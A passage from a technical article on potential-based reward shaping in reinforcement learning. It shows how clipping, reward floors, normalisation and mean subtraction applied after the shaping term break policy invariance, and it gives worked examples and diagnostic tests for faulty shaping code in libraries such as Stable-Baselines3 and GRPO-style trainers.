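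The profit is so large because the robot gains potential gradually and loses it all at once. If the rooms instead formed a corridor and the robot had to walk back the way it came, the shaping terms on the way back would be −1.02, −1.01 and −1. Clipping would shrink the first two by only 0.02 and 0.01, so the gains and losses would still largely cancel. A round trip would earn 0.029, and repeating it forever would earn about 0.50.

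If the potential rises abruptly and falls gradually, the error has the opposite sign. If the rooms of the ring have potentials 0, 3, 2 and 1, the step from A to B should earn 2.97 but earns 1, while the steps back down are penalized almost in full. A lap now loses 1.94. If a task had a shortcut that raised the potential by several points at once, clipping would make the shortcut less attractive than the long way round.

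Potential probably rises gradually and drops abruptly more often than the reverse. A game character may work through a level, lose a life and reappear at the start, or a robot may climb slowly and fall. Potential also drops abruptly at the end of an episode if the state before the terminal one has a high positive potential, because terminal states have potential zero.

### Task rewards that disappear

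Clipping can also erase the task reward. Suppose rewards are clipped at 1 and a step has a shaping term of 1.5, for example because the potential rises from 0.48 to 2 with a discount of 0.99. If the step also earns a task reward of 1, the sum is 2.5, which is clipped to 1. Without the task reward, the sum is 1.5, which is also clipped to 1, so the learner receives the same reward in both cases.

Two doors might connect the same two rooms, with a coin worth 1 behind one of them. If the shaping term is 1.5 for both steps, clipping makes their rewards equal, so the agent has no reason to choose the door with the coin. Clipping can also hide penalties. A collision penalty of 0.5 reduces the sum from 1.5 to 1, but the clipped reward stays the same. The faster the agent makes progress, the larger the penalty it can incur without lowering its clipped reward.

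At the lower bound, clipping can erase the difference in reward between success and failure. If room D has a pit that ends the episode with no task reward, falling in gives −3 before clipping, and leaving by the exit worth 1 gives −2. Clipping raises both to −1. The learner would still receive −1 for leaving if the exit were worth as much as 2.

If the shaping term is below the bound but adding the task reward pushes the sum above it, clipping removes only part of the task reward. With a bound of 1 and a shaping term of 0.5, a task reward of 1 adds only 0.5 to what the learner receives. The effect of a task reward then depends on the potentials, which were not meant to affect the best policy.

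### When clipping is harmless

A range clip does nothing if r + F always stays within its bounds, so the guarantee still holds. A designer can often arrange this by making the potentials smaller. If the potentials lie between 0 and K, the shaping term lies between −K and γK. Suppose the only task reward is 1 at the goal, and K is also 1. Ordinary steps then earn between −1 and 0.99, and the step into the goal earns 1 − Φ(s), which is between 0 and 1, so a clip to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing. In the four rooms, dividing the potentials by 3 is enough to make a lap earn zero again.

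Negative potentials leave less room below the upper clipping limit because the step into the goal adds a positive shaping term to the task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shortest-path potential, for example, rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The shortest path on their grids has 12 moves, so the last move has a shaping term of 1/12. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps, including turns, gets a task reward of about 0.944. The total is 1.028, so clipping at 1 would remove 0.028. This loss would hardly matter here, but a larger one could matter in a task where the last step raises the potential by more.

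Making the potentials smaller doesn't help if the code takes the sign of the reward. Dividing the potentials of the four rooms by 100 gives shaping terms of 0.0099, 0.0098, 0.0097 and −0.03 for a lap, but the learner still receives 1, 1, 1 and −1. A lap earns about 2.00 and circling forever earns about 51, as with the original potentials.

Standing still can be even better. With the shortest-path potential, the correct shaping term for staying at the start is 0.01 per step, and its sign is 1. An agent that stood there for all 324 steps would collect a discounted total of about 96. Walking to the goal in 20 steps would earn about 18, since each of those steps, including the last, would also count as 1. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar didn't use this wrapper.)

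### A floor at zero

Some robotics code clips the reward only from below. In LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots in simulation, the code in *Developing Custom Reward Functions* adds up the reward terms and replaces a negative total with zero if `only_positive_rewards` is on. The option is on by default in *legged_robot_config.py*.

The floor presumably exists to stop robots from ending episodes early. A robot that can't walk yet collects mostly penalties, so without the floor it could get a higher return by falling over at once. The floor ensures that staying upright can't lower its return.

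For a shaping term, though, a floor is worse than a symmetric clip. If there are no other rewards, the floor counts every gain in full and every loss as zero, so a lap of the four rooms earns 2.91 and endless laps earn about 74. A gradual fall in potential doesn't help. Walking up and down the corridor earned only 0.029 per round trip with the symmetric clip, but with the floor it also earns 2.91, or about 50 if the robot continues forever.

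The floor applies to the total, so other rewards can prevent this. A robot that earned at least 3 in task reward on every step could go round the four rooms without the floor ever changing its reward. The harm is greatest when the other rewards are small or negative, which is likely early in training. The floor can also erase the shaping's guidance then. If the penalties on a step add up to −2 and progress earns a shaping reward of 1, the total is −1 and the robot receives zero, the same as it would have received without the progress.

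Jeon and colleagues trained their humanoid in an open-source framework based on the Isaac Gym simulator, but their paper doesn't say whether training used such a floor. If it did, the floor would rarely have affected a robot that already ran well. At the printed weights, perfect speed tracking earns 15 per step and the posture potentials add up to at most 6, so losing all of that potential in one step would still leave at least 9 to offset the other penalties. A robot that still tracked its commands badly would have had a much smaller margin.

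In LeggedGym-Ex, it is easy to add the shaping term F before the floor by mistake. The code automatically finds every method that has a nonzero weight and a name starting with `_reward_`, and adds its result to the total before applying the floor. If a programmer writes F as one of these methods, the floor will apply to the total that includes F. The problem won't be visible in the log, because the code records each term separately before applying the floor, including shaping losses that never reach the learner.

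LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py* adds only one reward, the termination penalty, after applying the floor, so that the floor can't remove it. The shaping term F should also be added after the floor.

### Twenty runs with a floored bonus

The closest controlled evidence comes from the 20 runs in which Khabibullaev and Dandekar reproduced the bicycle problem. The formula for their bonus is max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)), where Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. They trained ten PPO agents with it on the lava grid and ten on the grid with an ordinary wall, for three million steps each. Other agents received exact shaping from the same potential:

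| Result | Wall, exact shaping | Wall, floored bonus | Lava, exact shaping | Lava, floored bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Final success | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Runs that never learned | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On the grid with the wall, agents trained without shaping had an average success rate of 0.89, so the bonus kept PPO from learning a task it could otherwise learn. When agents trained with the bonus always took the action they rated highest, they went in loops in at least 99.7 per cent of test episodes.

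Khabibullaev and Dandekar also calculated the bonus from a loop. Over a full loop, the gains and losses in potential are equal, and the floor removes the losses, so the bonus is half the sum of the absolute changes in potential. The smallest loop goes back and forth between two neighbouring cells. It takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round twice, and earns up to 0.118. If the agent repeats it forever, the discounted total is about 2.0, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

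The agents seem to have found better loops than the two-cell one. In 324 steps, that loop would earn at most about 6.4, but episodes that timed out collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 with exact shaping. The agents probably walked further before turning, since turns take time and earn nothing.

With the floored bonus, 7.7 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps on the lava grid ended in the lava, a much smaller share than without shaping or with exact shaping. But this was the only reward from which the agents learned nothing, so comparing the rewards by deaths alone would have been misleading.

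Unlike exact shaping with a floor under the total reward, the bonus omits γ and floors the shaping term before adding the task reward. Neither difference is likely to explain the loops. The potential is negative, so omitting γ would encourage an agent to finish sooner, and without the floor the differences in potential would add up to zero around any loop. Flooring the total instead would have given the agents the same rewards, because the task reward in both grids is zero except on the step into the goal, where the potential also rises.

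So the runs are good evidence against clipping r + F from below in tasks where reward is rare. They show less about clipping to the range from −1 to 1, because with potentials between −1 and 0, that clip would have left almost every reward unchanged. All the runs used the same PPO configuration with reward normalisation, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on those settings.

### Clip the task reward, then add the shaping term

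The repair is to change the order:

```
faulty:    reward  =  clip(r + F)
correct:   reward  =  clip(r) + F
```

The theorem holds for any task reward, including a clipped one. Suppose the exit in the four rooms is again worth 10. Clipping reduces this to 1, and in room D the Q-values for leaving, waiting one step and doing a lap are 1, 0.99 and 0.96. The shaping term then lowers each by 3, so leaving is still best.

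This preserves the best policy for the clipped task, which may not be the best policy for the original one. For example, suppose room B also has an exit worth 2. In the original task, a robot in B should walk on to D, because an exit worth 10 two steps later is worth 9.80 now. After clipping, both exits are worth 1, so the robot should leave from B. Shaping neither causes this error nor corrects it. Recovering the original best policy requires either leaving the task reward unclipped or choosing a range wide enough that walking on to D is still better. The same applies to a floor.

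For Atari games in Stable-Baselines3, the shaping wrapper should go around the Atari wrapper. The Atari wrapper also repeats actions, so this order solves the repeated-action problem from the previous section too. If the Atari wrapper treats a lost life as the end of an episode, the shaping code will receive the same signal as the learner and can set the potential to zero. The drawback is that the shaping wrapper receives small greyscale images as observations, so a potential based on, say, the character's position would have to get that position from elsewhere, such as the game's memory. Alternatively, the programmer can set `clip_reward` to false and clip r inside the shaping wrapper before adding F.

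With the correct order, the total can exceed the clipping range, which might bring back the large errors that clipping was meant to prevent. Smaller potentials limit this. If they lie between 0 and 1 and the code clips the task reward to between −1 and 1, the total stays between −2 and 1.99.

Clipping the learner's errors is a different matter. The refined Atari agent in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* clipped both its errors and its rewards. Exact shaping leaves the one-step errors unchanged once the learner's value estimates have fallen by Φ, so an error clip then acts on the same numbers with and without shaping. The "clip" setting in PPO doesn't touch the reward either. It limits how much each update can change the policy. (Reward normalisers, however, often clip the reward after rescaling it, and that clip can break telescoping too.)

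Correcting the order of clipping and shaping doesn't repair rewards already in a replay buffer. Adding (γ − g)Φ(s′) to each stored reward corrects a discount mismatch, because that error depends only on the potential. After clipping, however, a stored −1 could have come from a sum of −1, −2 or −3, and the potentials alone aren't enough to determine which. The affected transitions have to be discarded unless the buffer also contains the original task rewards.

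## Rescaling and normalising the reward after shaping is added

Unlike clipping, which shrinks only large rewards, rescaling multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the potentials still cancel as long as that factor stays fixed. Reward normalisers keep re-estimating the factor during training, so the potentials may not cancel exactly. Some code also subtracts the average reward, which can change the best policy even if the average stays constant.

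### A fixed factor

If every reward is multiplied by a positive number c, every return is too, so the policies keep their order. The potentials simply absorb the factor:

```
c(r + F)  =  cr + γ[ cΦ(s′) ] − [ cΦ(s) ]
```

Multiplying the shaped reward by a constant c is exactly the same as shaping a task with reward cr using the potential cΦ. The constant must be positive because a negative one would make the worst policy the best.

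Multiplying F alone by a constant k is just as safe, since kF = γ[kΦ(s′)] − [kΦ(s)] is exact shaping with potential kΦ. A negative k reverses the guidance and will probably slow learning, but the best policy stays the same. A programmer can also scale r and F by different factors, such as dividing r by 50 and F by 3.

Multiplying the rewards by a fixed factor can still affect training. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that, for one common type of learner, multiplying the rewards by k makes no difference if one also divides the learning rate by k. Changing only the rewards therefore in effect changes the learning rate. Some learners choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a temperature. For them, multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing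 α by 10, so the policy they aim for becomes less random. Exact shaping doesn't have this side effect because it lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount.

### A factor that changes during an episode

Now let c_t be the factor at step t. The potential of s_t enters the return twice, and the two entries carry different factors:

```
step t−1 adds:        γ^t × c_(t−1) × Φ(s_t)
step t subtracts:     γ^t × c_t × Φ(s_t)
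left in the return:   γ^t × ( c_(t−1) − c_t ) × Φ(s_t)
```

In an episode that reaches a terminal state, the shaping terms therefore sum to

−c_0Φ(s_0) + Σγ^t(c_{t−1} − c_t)Φ(s_t),

where the sum starts at t = 1. If the potential is 10 and the factor drops by 0.001 per step, 0.01 is left over on each step, before discounting. A discount mismatch of 0.001 leaves the same amount.

Unlike a discount mismatch, a falling scale factor can leave only a limited total error, because the factor can't fall below zero. If the potentials lie between 0 and K and the factor falls from 1 to 0.9 over an episode, the leftover shaping terms add up to at most 0.1K.

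The moving factor also multiplies the task reward, and this can outweigh its effect on the shaping. In room D of the four rooms, the potential is 3 and leaving is worth 10. When the factor drops by 0.001, the shaping makes a step of waiting about 0.003 more attractive, but the reward at the exit falls by 0.01, so waiting becomes about 0.007 less attractive overall.

That net effect follows a simple rule. Let V(s) be the true value of each state under the best policy. Müller and Kudenko note that if Φ equals V, the shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other. (In a random environment, this is true on average.) Multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change those signs, so the best policy survives however much the factor moves. For any other potential, one can write Φ as V plus an error. The part with V is safe, and what remains is

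(c_{t−1} − c_t) × (Φ(s_t) − V(s_t)).

A moving scale therefore does little harm when the potential is a good estimate of the true value, and more harm when the potential is a rough heuristic.

### What PPO code does to the reward

The normaliser in Stable-Baselines3, VecNormalize, processes each reward as follows:

1. It keeps a running sum for each copy of the environment. At every step, it multiplies the old sum by a discount of its own and adds the new reward.
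2. It updates a running variance with the new sums from all the copies.
3. It divides the reward by the square root of that variance, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. It doesn't subtract a mean from the reward, although it does from observations.
4. It clips the result to the range from −10 to 10.
5. If an episode has ended, it sets that copy's sum back to zero.

Gymnasium has a similar wrapper that doesn't clip. One line of its documentation describes it as normalising rewards "to a mean and standard deviation", but the code only divides the reward, without subtracting a mean. According to a note in Gymnasium, the older Gym library computed the running sum incorrectly from version 0.25 until a fix in 0.27, so an upgrade could change the scale at which the learner receives the same shaped reward.

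The normaliser's own discount, 0.99 by default in both libraries, doesn't have to match the learner's γ for policy invariance. It only affects the size of the divisor, and that size is harmless once the divisor stops changing. With a constant reward of 1, for example, the running sum approaches 100 if this discount is 0.99 and 1,000 if it is 0.999.

The running sum gives the most weight to the latest reward, whereas a return gives the most weight to the first, so the shaping terms don't cancel in the running sum. For an agent that stands still at potential K, the sum approaches −K. If a designer makes the potentials in a sparse-reward task a hundred times larger to strengthen the guidance, the divisor also becomes nearly a hundred times larger. The learner then receives shaping rewards of about the same size as before, but task rewards about a hundredth of their old size.

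How fast does the divisor move? Suppose the running variance gives every past sample equal weight, there are eight copies of the environment, and the newest sums have the same mean as the earlier ones but twice the variance:

| Samples so far | Rise in the divisor in one step | Leftover per step, per unit of potential |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | about 0.04% | 0.0004 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0004% | 0.000004 |

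In the first row, the leftover is as large as the one from omitting γ when the learner's discount is 0.99. By the last row, it is 2,500 times smaller. The moving scale therefore mostly matters early in training, so it is unlikely to explain why an agent still loiters after millions of steps.

The clip still applies late in training. It cuts off the part of any reward that exceeds ten times the divisor in magnitude, so a rare, large drop in potential can lose part of its penalty.

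### A critic that lags behind

When the divisor changes, the critic's values are suddenly on the wrong scale. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention that exact shaping leaves PPO's one-step errors only approximately unchanged under VecNormalize, and one can work out by how much. Let δ be the one-step error without shaping or scaling. Suppose the critic has learned (V − Φ) at an old factor c_0, and the rewards now arrive with factor c:

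```
δ′  =  c(r + F) + c_0[ γV(s′) − γΦ(s′) ] − c_0[ V(s) − Φ(s) ]
    =  c_0 δ + (c − c_0)(r + F)
```

Suppose the factor suddenly falls from 1 to 0.9 in room D. Leaving has a shaped reward of 7, so its error goes from 0 to −0.70. Staying has a shaped reward of −0.03, so its error goes from −0.10 to −0.097. Staying temporarily looks better than leaving. Shaping doesn't cause this, since without it leaving would look even worse, with an error of −1.00. The critic corrects the mistake as it learns the new scale.

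In sparse tasks without shaping, r is zero on almost every step, and so is the extra error. Shaping makes the extra error (c − c_0)F on every step that changes the potential.

Shaping also changes the normalised reward for the first success. If an agent collects N samples of zero reward and then reaches the goal for the first time, the divisor is roughly the goal reward divided by √N. The normalised reward is then about √N, whatever the size of the goal reward, and after more than about 100 samples the clip cuts it to 10. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shortest-path potential, an agent that has always stayed at the start until time ran out has received 0.01 per step, and the standard deviation of its running sums is about 0.26. If it then reaches the goal in 20 steps, the normalised reward for the last step is about 4 instead of 10.

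This might have contributed to the runs with the small view that never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar named the scale of the shaping as one possible explanation for those runs but didn't test it. However, PPO code usually also standardises the advantages in each batch, which would undo much of the difference. All 160 of their runs used the normaliser, so a comparison would need new runs without it. The normaliser didn't stop exact shaping from working on the lava grid, where the same potential clearly sped up learning.

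### Normalised rewards in a replay buffer

PPO discards each batch after using it, so rewards normalised with old scales soon disappear, but a replay buffer can keep them. Suppose an agent entered a state with potential 10 when the divisor was 2, and left it on another occasion when the divisor was 1. If the buffer stores the normalised rewards, the learner gains about 5 for entering and loses 10 for leaving. Passing through the state then carries a net penalty of about 5 that doesn't come from the task reward.

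Averaging over many visits helps only if the agent entered and left the state equally often at each scale.

As with a changing discount, it is safer to store the raw rewards and normalise them when the learner samples them. VecNormalize supports this with `get_original_reward`, which returns the latest raw rewards, and `normalize_reward`, which scales any reward with the current statistics without updating them. All rewards in a sampled batch are then scaled by the same factor, so their shaping terms are consistent with each other. The factor can still change between batches, and the critic has to adjust when it does.

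### Subtracting the mean

Some code standardises rewards by subtracting their running mean μ before dividing. The documentation of lagom, another reinforcement-learning library, warns against this because it "will alter the reward shape" and might make performance worse.

In a task that never ends, a fixed μ is harmless. Every policy loses μ on every step, for a total of μ/(1 − γ). In an episode of T steps, however, the loss is

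μ(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

which depends on T. A positive mean becomes a charge for every step, so the agent has a reason to hurry, and a negative mean becomes a bonus that gives it a reason to delay.

Suppose room B of the four rooms has a second exit, worth 6. Walking on from B to the exit in D is still the best policy, with a value of 9.80. A robot that walks from A to the exit in D collects shaped rewards of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 7, with a mean of about 2.49. Subtracting that mean from each reward makes walking on from B worth 2.42 and leaving from B worth 3.52. These values omit the potential of B, which affects both choices equally. The robot therefore switches to the nearer exit. Its mean reward then rises to about 3.00, which reduces the value of walking on to 0.91 and strengthens the robot's preference for the wrong exit.

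In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1, so the mean without shaping is exactly −1. Subtracting it makes every reward zero, and the agent no longer has any reason to leave the valley. With exact shaping, subtracting the mean leaves F minus the average of F on each step. If the potentials are positive and every episode ends at the goal, that average is negative, so subtracting it adds a small bonus to every step, and the agent would do best to stay in the valley.

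A proof by Sun and colleagues appears to contradict this, but it applies only to tasks that never end. They show that replacing r by kr + b, with k positive, preserves the optimal policy because it multiplies every Q-value by k and adds b/(1 − γ). That added term is the discounted sum of b over infinitely many steps.

In episodic tasks, Müller and Kudenko point out that shifting the reward by a constant lacks the last-step correction that shifting the potential includes. Subtracting the mean reward μ is equivalent to using a constant potential of μ/(1 − γ), except at the last step. With μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last step should subtract 10 from the reward, but mean subtraction takes off only 0.1. The agent therefore gains the missing 9.9 when it ends the episode.

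Sun and colleagues also show that adding b to every reward is equivalent to lowering the learner's initial value estimates by b/(1 − γ). A positive b therefore makes the agent cautious about actions it hasn't tried, which can help when it learns from a fixed dataset. A negative b makes it explore. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative shift helped Q-learning more than a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen states. This is consistent with the problem above, because a per-step penalty can't lead the agent to a worse ending if the goal is the only ending.

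By the same equivalence, subtracting a positive mean encourages exploration. But a running mean keeps changing, and the critic has to track those changes as well. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the mean shifts the correct value of each state by 1 in a task that never ends.

### Normalising within a group of answers

Mean subtraction is standard in training language models. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and the learner compares them with one another instead of training a critic. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of an answer as its total reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

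Exact shaping is safe here because all the answers start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s_0) to every return, and subtracting the mean removes it. For example, if two correct answers have a return of 1 and two wrong ones have a return of 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 and −1. If the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the returns become 0.7 and −0.3, but the advantages are still 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless because the divisor is the same for every step of every answer in the group.

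But this also means that exact shaping can't speed up learning, because the learner receives the same advantages with and without it. If shaping does change the advantages in such a set-up, the discount or the final potential is wrong.

The order of operations becomes important when the learner scores individual steps. Suppose it pools the step rewards of all the answers, subtracts their mean from each one, and only then adds them up for each answer. Take two answers of 3 and 6 steps, each with rewards that total 1. The pooled mean is 2/9, so before any division

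```
3 steps:    1 − 3 × 2/9  =  +1/3
6 steps:    1 − 6 × 2/9  =  −1/3
```

The two answers are equally good, but the shorter one now looks better. If both totals were −1, the longer one would look better.

With this procedure, shaping can affect which answer wins. Suppose a correct answer takes 6 steps and has a task reward of 1, while a wrong one takes 3 steps and has a task reward of 0. The discount is 1, and the potential is minus the number of subgoals still to complete, with zero at the end of every answer. Exact shaping adds −Φ(s_0) to both totals:

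| Potential of the prompt | Totals (correct, wrong) | Pooled mean | Correct answer, 6 steps | Wrong answer, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1/9 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| −1 | 2, 1 | 3/9 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3, 2 | 5/9 | −1/3 | +1/3 |

When there are two subgoals, the learner reinforces the wrong answer. The shaping term is correct in every row, and the error comes entirely from centring the rewards before summing them.

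To avoid this, the learner should add up the rewards first and then subtract the mean of the totals. For credit on individual steps, it can compare the returns that follow different visits to the same state, as in GiGPO, an earlier method that Zheng and colleagues describe. If exact shaping uses the same discount as the returns, it lowers them all by the same Φ(s), which again cancels in the comparison.

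Zheng and colleagues wanted the potentials to make a difference, so they put them in a separate advantage instead of the reward. Their method, PGPO, trains language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, such as finding and heating a mug in a simulated house. It estimates a state's potential as the average return after visits to it, computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each action, and standardises this across all actions taken in the same state. PGPO then adds the resulting advantage to GiGPO's, with a weight that shrinks as the agent succeeds more often.

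Standardising removes most of the shaping formula. All the actions in a group start from the same state, so subtracting the mean cancels −Φ(s), and dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ. The resulting advantages rank the actions by the estimated value of the state each one leads to. PGPO sets γ to 1 by default, but almost any other positive value would give the same advantages. The division also removes the size of the differences, so two actions that lead to states worth 0.50 and 0.51 get the same advantages as two that lead to states worth 0 and 1.

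Zheng and colleagues say they use potentials as a training signal and don't claim policy invariance. They report strong results against other group-based methods on two benchmarks. These results are evidence that the signal is useful, but they don't show that it preserves the best policy.

Another recent agent-training paper is less consistent. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward a web-browsing agent for reaching milestones. They state the exact shaping formula but say their method departs from the classical setting because exact shaping is rarely tractable when the true potentials are unknown. But the theorem holds for any potential, so a poor one can slow learning but doesn't affect the guarantee. They also write that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guarantees that the agent won't be biased against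 its main goal, but this doesn't follow without exact shaping. Their training did raise a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on a web benchmark from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent, so the milestones evidently helped in practice.

### Normalise first, then shape

In his review, Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can change the relative scale of the task reward and the shaping term. He suggests monitoring, and perhaps normalising, the two separately, but calls this "an implementation choice rather than a condition for policy invariance".

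Invariance requires the factor on F to be the same on the step that enters a state and the step that leaves it. Dividing r + F by a single fixed constant satisfies this, so r and F don't need separate normalisers. A shared divisor also leaves the ratio of r to F unchanged on any one step. Separate normalisation can still break invariance. If code divides F by its own running standard deviation, the return contains a (c_{t−1} − c_t)Φ(s_t) term, where c_t is the factor on F at step t. Dividing the sum r + F by its running standard deviation leaves a term of the same form.

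The simplest repair is to normalise the task reward alone and then add an exact shaping term:

```
faulty:    reward  =  normalise(r + F)
correct:   reward  =  normalise(r) + F
```

The normaliser can still change the task reward, as it would without shaping, but the shaping term F telescopes exactly. If F is too large or too small relative to the normalised reward, the designer can multiply the potential Φ by a single constant for the whole run.

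In Stable-Baselines3, this takes some rearranging, because VecNormalize usually goes around everything else and handles observations as well as rewards. With PPO, one can use two copies of it and put the shaping code between them:

```
environments
  →  VecNormalize(norm_obs=False)       scales r only
  →  shaping code                       adds F
  →  VecNormalize(norm_reward=False)    scales observations only
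  →  PPO
```

The shaping code then receives raw observations. It has to detect the end of an episode, because the observation it receives at that point already belongs to the next one. The last state of the old episode is stored separately in `terminal_observation`. If the episode hit a time limit and the learner bootstraps from that state's estimated value, the shaping code needs the potential of that state, not of the new starting state.

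The other repair is to freeze the statistics. In Gymnasium, setting `update_running_mean` to false stops the updates, but the wrapper still divides the reward. In Stable-Baselines3's VecNormalize, setting `training` to false does the same, but it also freezes the observation statistics unless a separate VecNormalize instance handles those. Freezing doesn't turn off VecNormalize's clipping, so `clip_reward` has to be high enough never to take effect.

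Freezing the divisor too early can be worse than not freezing it. If a sparse task has produced only zero rewards for a million samples, the divisor is about 0.0001, and a goal reward of 0.94 would reach the learner as more than 9,000 in Gymnasium, which doesn't clip the scaled reward. A designer who knows the range of the potentials and the largest task reward can avoid the problem by choosing a fixed divisor by hand.

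If the scale of r + F must keep changing, the learner can at least hold it constant within each batch and rescale the critic between batches. When the scale changes from c_0 to c, multiplying the critic's output by c/c_0 removes the extra error (c − c_0)(r + F), so the one-step errors are again the errors without shaping multiplied by a single factor.

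## Tests that reveal a broken shaping term

A programmer can find a wrong discount, clipping, or a changing reward scale without training an agent, by comparing the rewards that reach the learner with those that exact shaping would produce. The tests range from one that needs a single step to one that needs dozens of training runs and gives the least certain result.

All the tests use the reward in the learner's update, not the one the environment or the shaping code returns. For PPO, this is the reward in the batch of collected experience. For a learner with a replay buffer, it is the reward in a sampled batch, after any rescaling. The programmer should also record the task reward, the states before and after the step, and whether and why the episode ended there. Ideally, the tests read γ from the running learner instead of a settings file and recompute the potentials from the recorded states,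 because a value stored in the wrapper may be out of date.

Below, F is the received reward minus the task reward. Clipping and normalising act on the sum of the task reward and the shaping term, so steps with zero task reward give the cleanest test.

### One step

Solving F = gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the shaping discount gives

g = (F + Φ(s)) / Φ(s′).

With γ = 0.99, if the potential rises from 2 to 3 and F is 0.97, then g = (0.97 + 2)/3 = 0.99. If F is 1, then g = 1 and the code has left out γ. If the wrapper adds shaping on every frame of a four-frame action, g = 0.96 when the potential stays constant.

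The formula also divides any rounding error in F by Φ(s′), so steps into states with large potentials give the most accurate values of g. When Φ(s′) is 0.1, rounding the logged reward to two decimals can shift g by 0.05, which is five times the error from omitting a γ of 0.99. On a step into a terminal state, Φ(s′) is zero and the formula fails, but F should equal −Φ(s).

Checking only one step can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the robot walks back from potential 3 to potential 2. The exact shaping term is −1.02, but clipping at −1 changes it to −1. The formula then gives g = (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, as if γ were missing, although the discount in the code is correct.

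### A straight line through many steps

More steps separate the two faults. Under exact shaping, F + Φ(s) equals γΦ(s′), so plotting one against the other gives a straight line through zero with slope γ. For the lap of the four rooms, with γ = 0.99, the values of F + Φ(s) are:

| Move | Φ(s′) | Exact shaping | γ omitted | Clipped to [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
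| B to C | 2 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.98 |
| C to D | 3 | 2.97 | 3 | 2.97 |
| D to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A wrong discount changes the slope of the line, but every point still falls on it. Clipping moves a few points far from the line and leaves most of them where they were.

To recognise rescaling as well, one can fit F = aΦ(s′) − bΦ(s) + k to steps that don't end the episode:

| What happened to the reward | a/b | b | k | Fit |
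|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shaping | γ | 1 | 0 | Perfect |
| Wrong discount | g | 1 | 0 | Perfect |
| Multiplied by a fixed c (harmless) | γ | c | 0 | Perfect |
| Fixed mean μ subtracted | γ | 1 | −μ | Perfect |
| Clipped | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Large errors on a few steps |
| Scale still moving | About γ | Drifts | 0 | Errors that change over time |

The steps must include some waiting and backward moves, because if every step raises the potential by exactly 1, the fit can't determine a, b and k separately.

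A nonzero k can also have a harmless cause. The shaping code may use the tester's potential plus a constant, which changes F by the same amount on every step before the last. The last step of an episode distinguishes this from mean subtraction, because the shifted potential changes F there by the whole constant, while mean subtraction changes it only by μ.

For the method that trains a potential on a vision language model's preferences, Bahrpeyma leaves open whether the replay buffer refreshes both potentials of a stored transition or only the second. The fit would also answer this question. If the buffer refreshes only the second, each point in a sampled batch will miss the line by the change in Φ(s) since the transition was stored.

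### Whole episodes and loops

A random sample of steps may miss the first and last steps of an episode, where wrappers often go wrong. The next test sums γ^t F over a whole episode and compares the result with the telescoped value, γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), taking Φ(s_T) as zero if the last state is terminal. It should cover an episode that reaches the goal, one that fails and one that runs out of time.

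Suppose the environment resets automatically and the shaping code mistakes the next episode's start state for this episode's final state. With Khabibullaev and Dandekar's shortest-path potential, which is −1 at the start, the shaping rewards of a 20-step success should add up to 1, but with this bug they add up to about 0.18. The first 19 steps would still pass the single-step test.

A loop of L steps starts and ends at the same potential, so the discounted sum of its shaping terms should be (γ^L − 1)Φ(s_0). This is positive when γ < 1 and Φ(s_0) is negative, although Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping. For the six-action loop between two neighbouring cells, Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a value of up to about 0.06. This gain is no reason to keep looping, but a test that requires every loop to sum to zero will reject correct code.

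Different loops expose different faults. Here are the discounted sums for waiting 100 steps in room D and for one lap from A:

| Reward received | 100 steps of waiting in D | One lap from A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact shaping | −1.90 | 0 |
| γ omitted | 0 | 0.06 |
| Clipped to [−1, 1] | −1.90 | 1.94 |
| Negative rewards raised to zero | 0 | 2.91 |
| Halved by a fixed factor (harmless) | −0.95 | 0 |

Waiting at a high potential is a sensitive test for a wrong discount, but it can't reveal the symmetric clip because no reward is large enough to trigger it. A lap that climbs slowly and drops suddenly reveals the clip but is not sensitive to a wrong discount. The last row fails the waiting test although nothing is wrong. Dividing out any fixed factor first, using the b from the fit, prevents this false alarm.

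The gap between the observed and predicted sums is in the same units as the discounted task reward, so the tester can judge whether it matters. For example, a gap of 1.94 per lap is serious when the exit is worth 1.

The undiscounted sum of shaping rewards from a training log is misleading here too. Over 100 steps of waiting in D, the sum is −3 for exact shaping and 0 when γ is omitted, so a tester who expects it to match the change in potential will pass the faulty code and fail the correct code.

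### A task small enough to solve exactly

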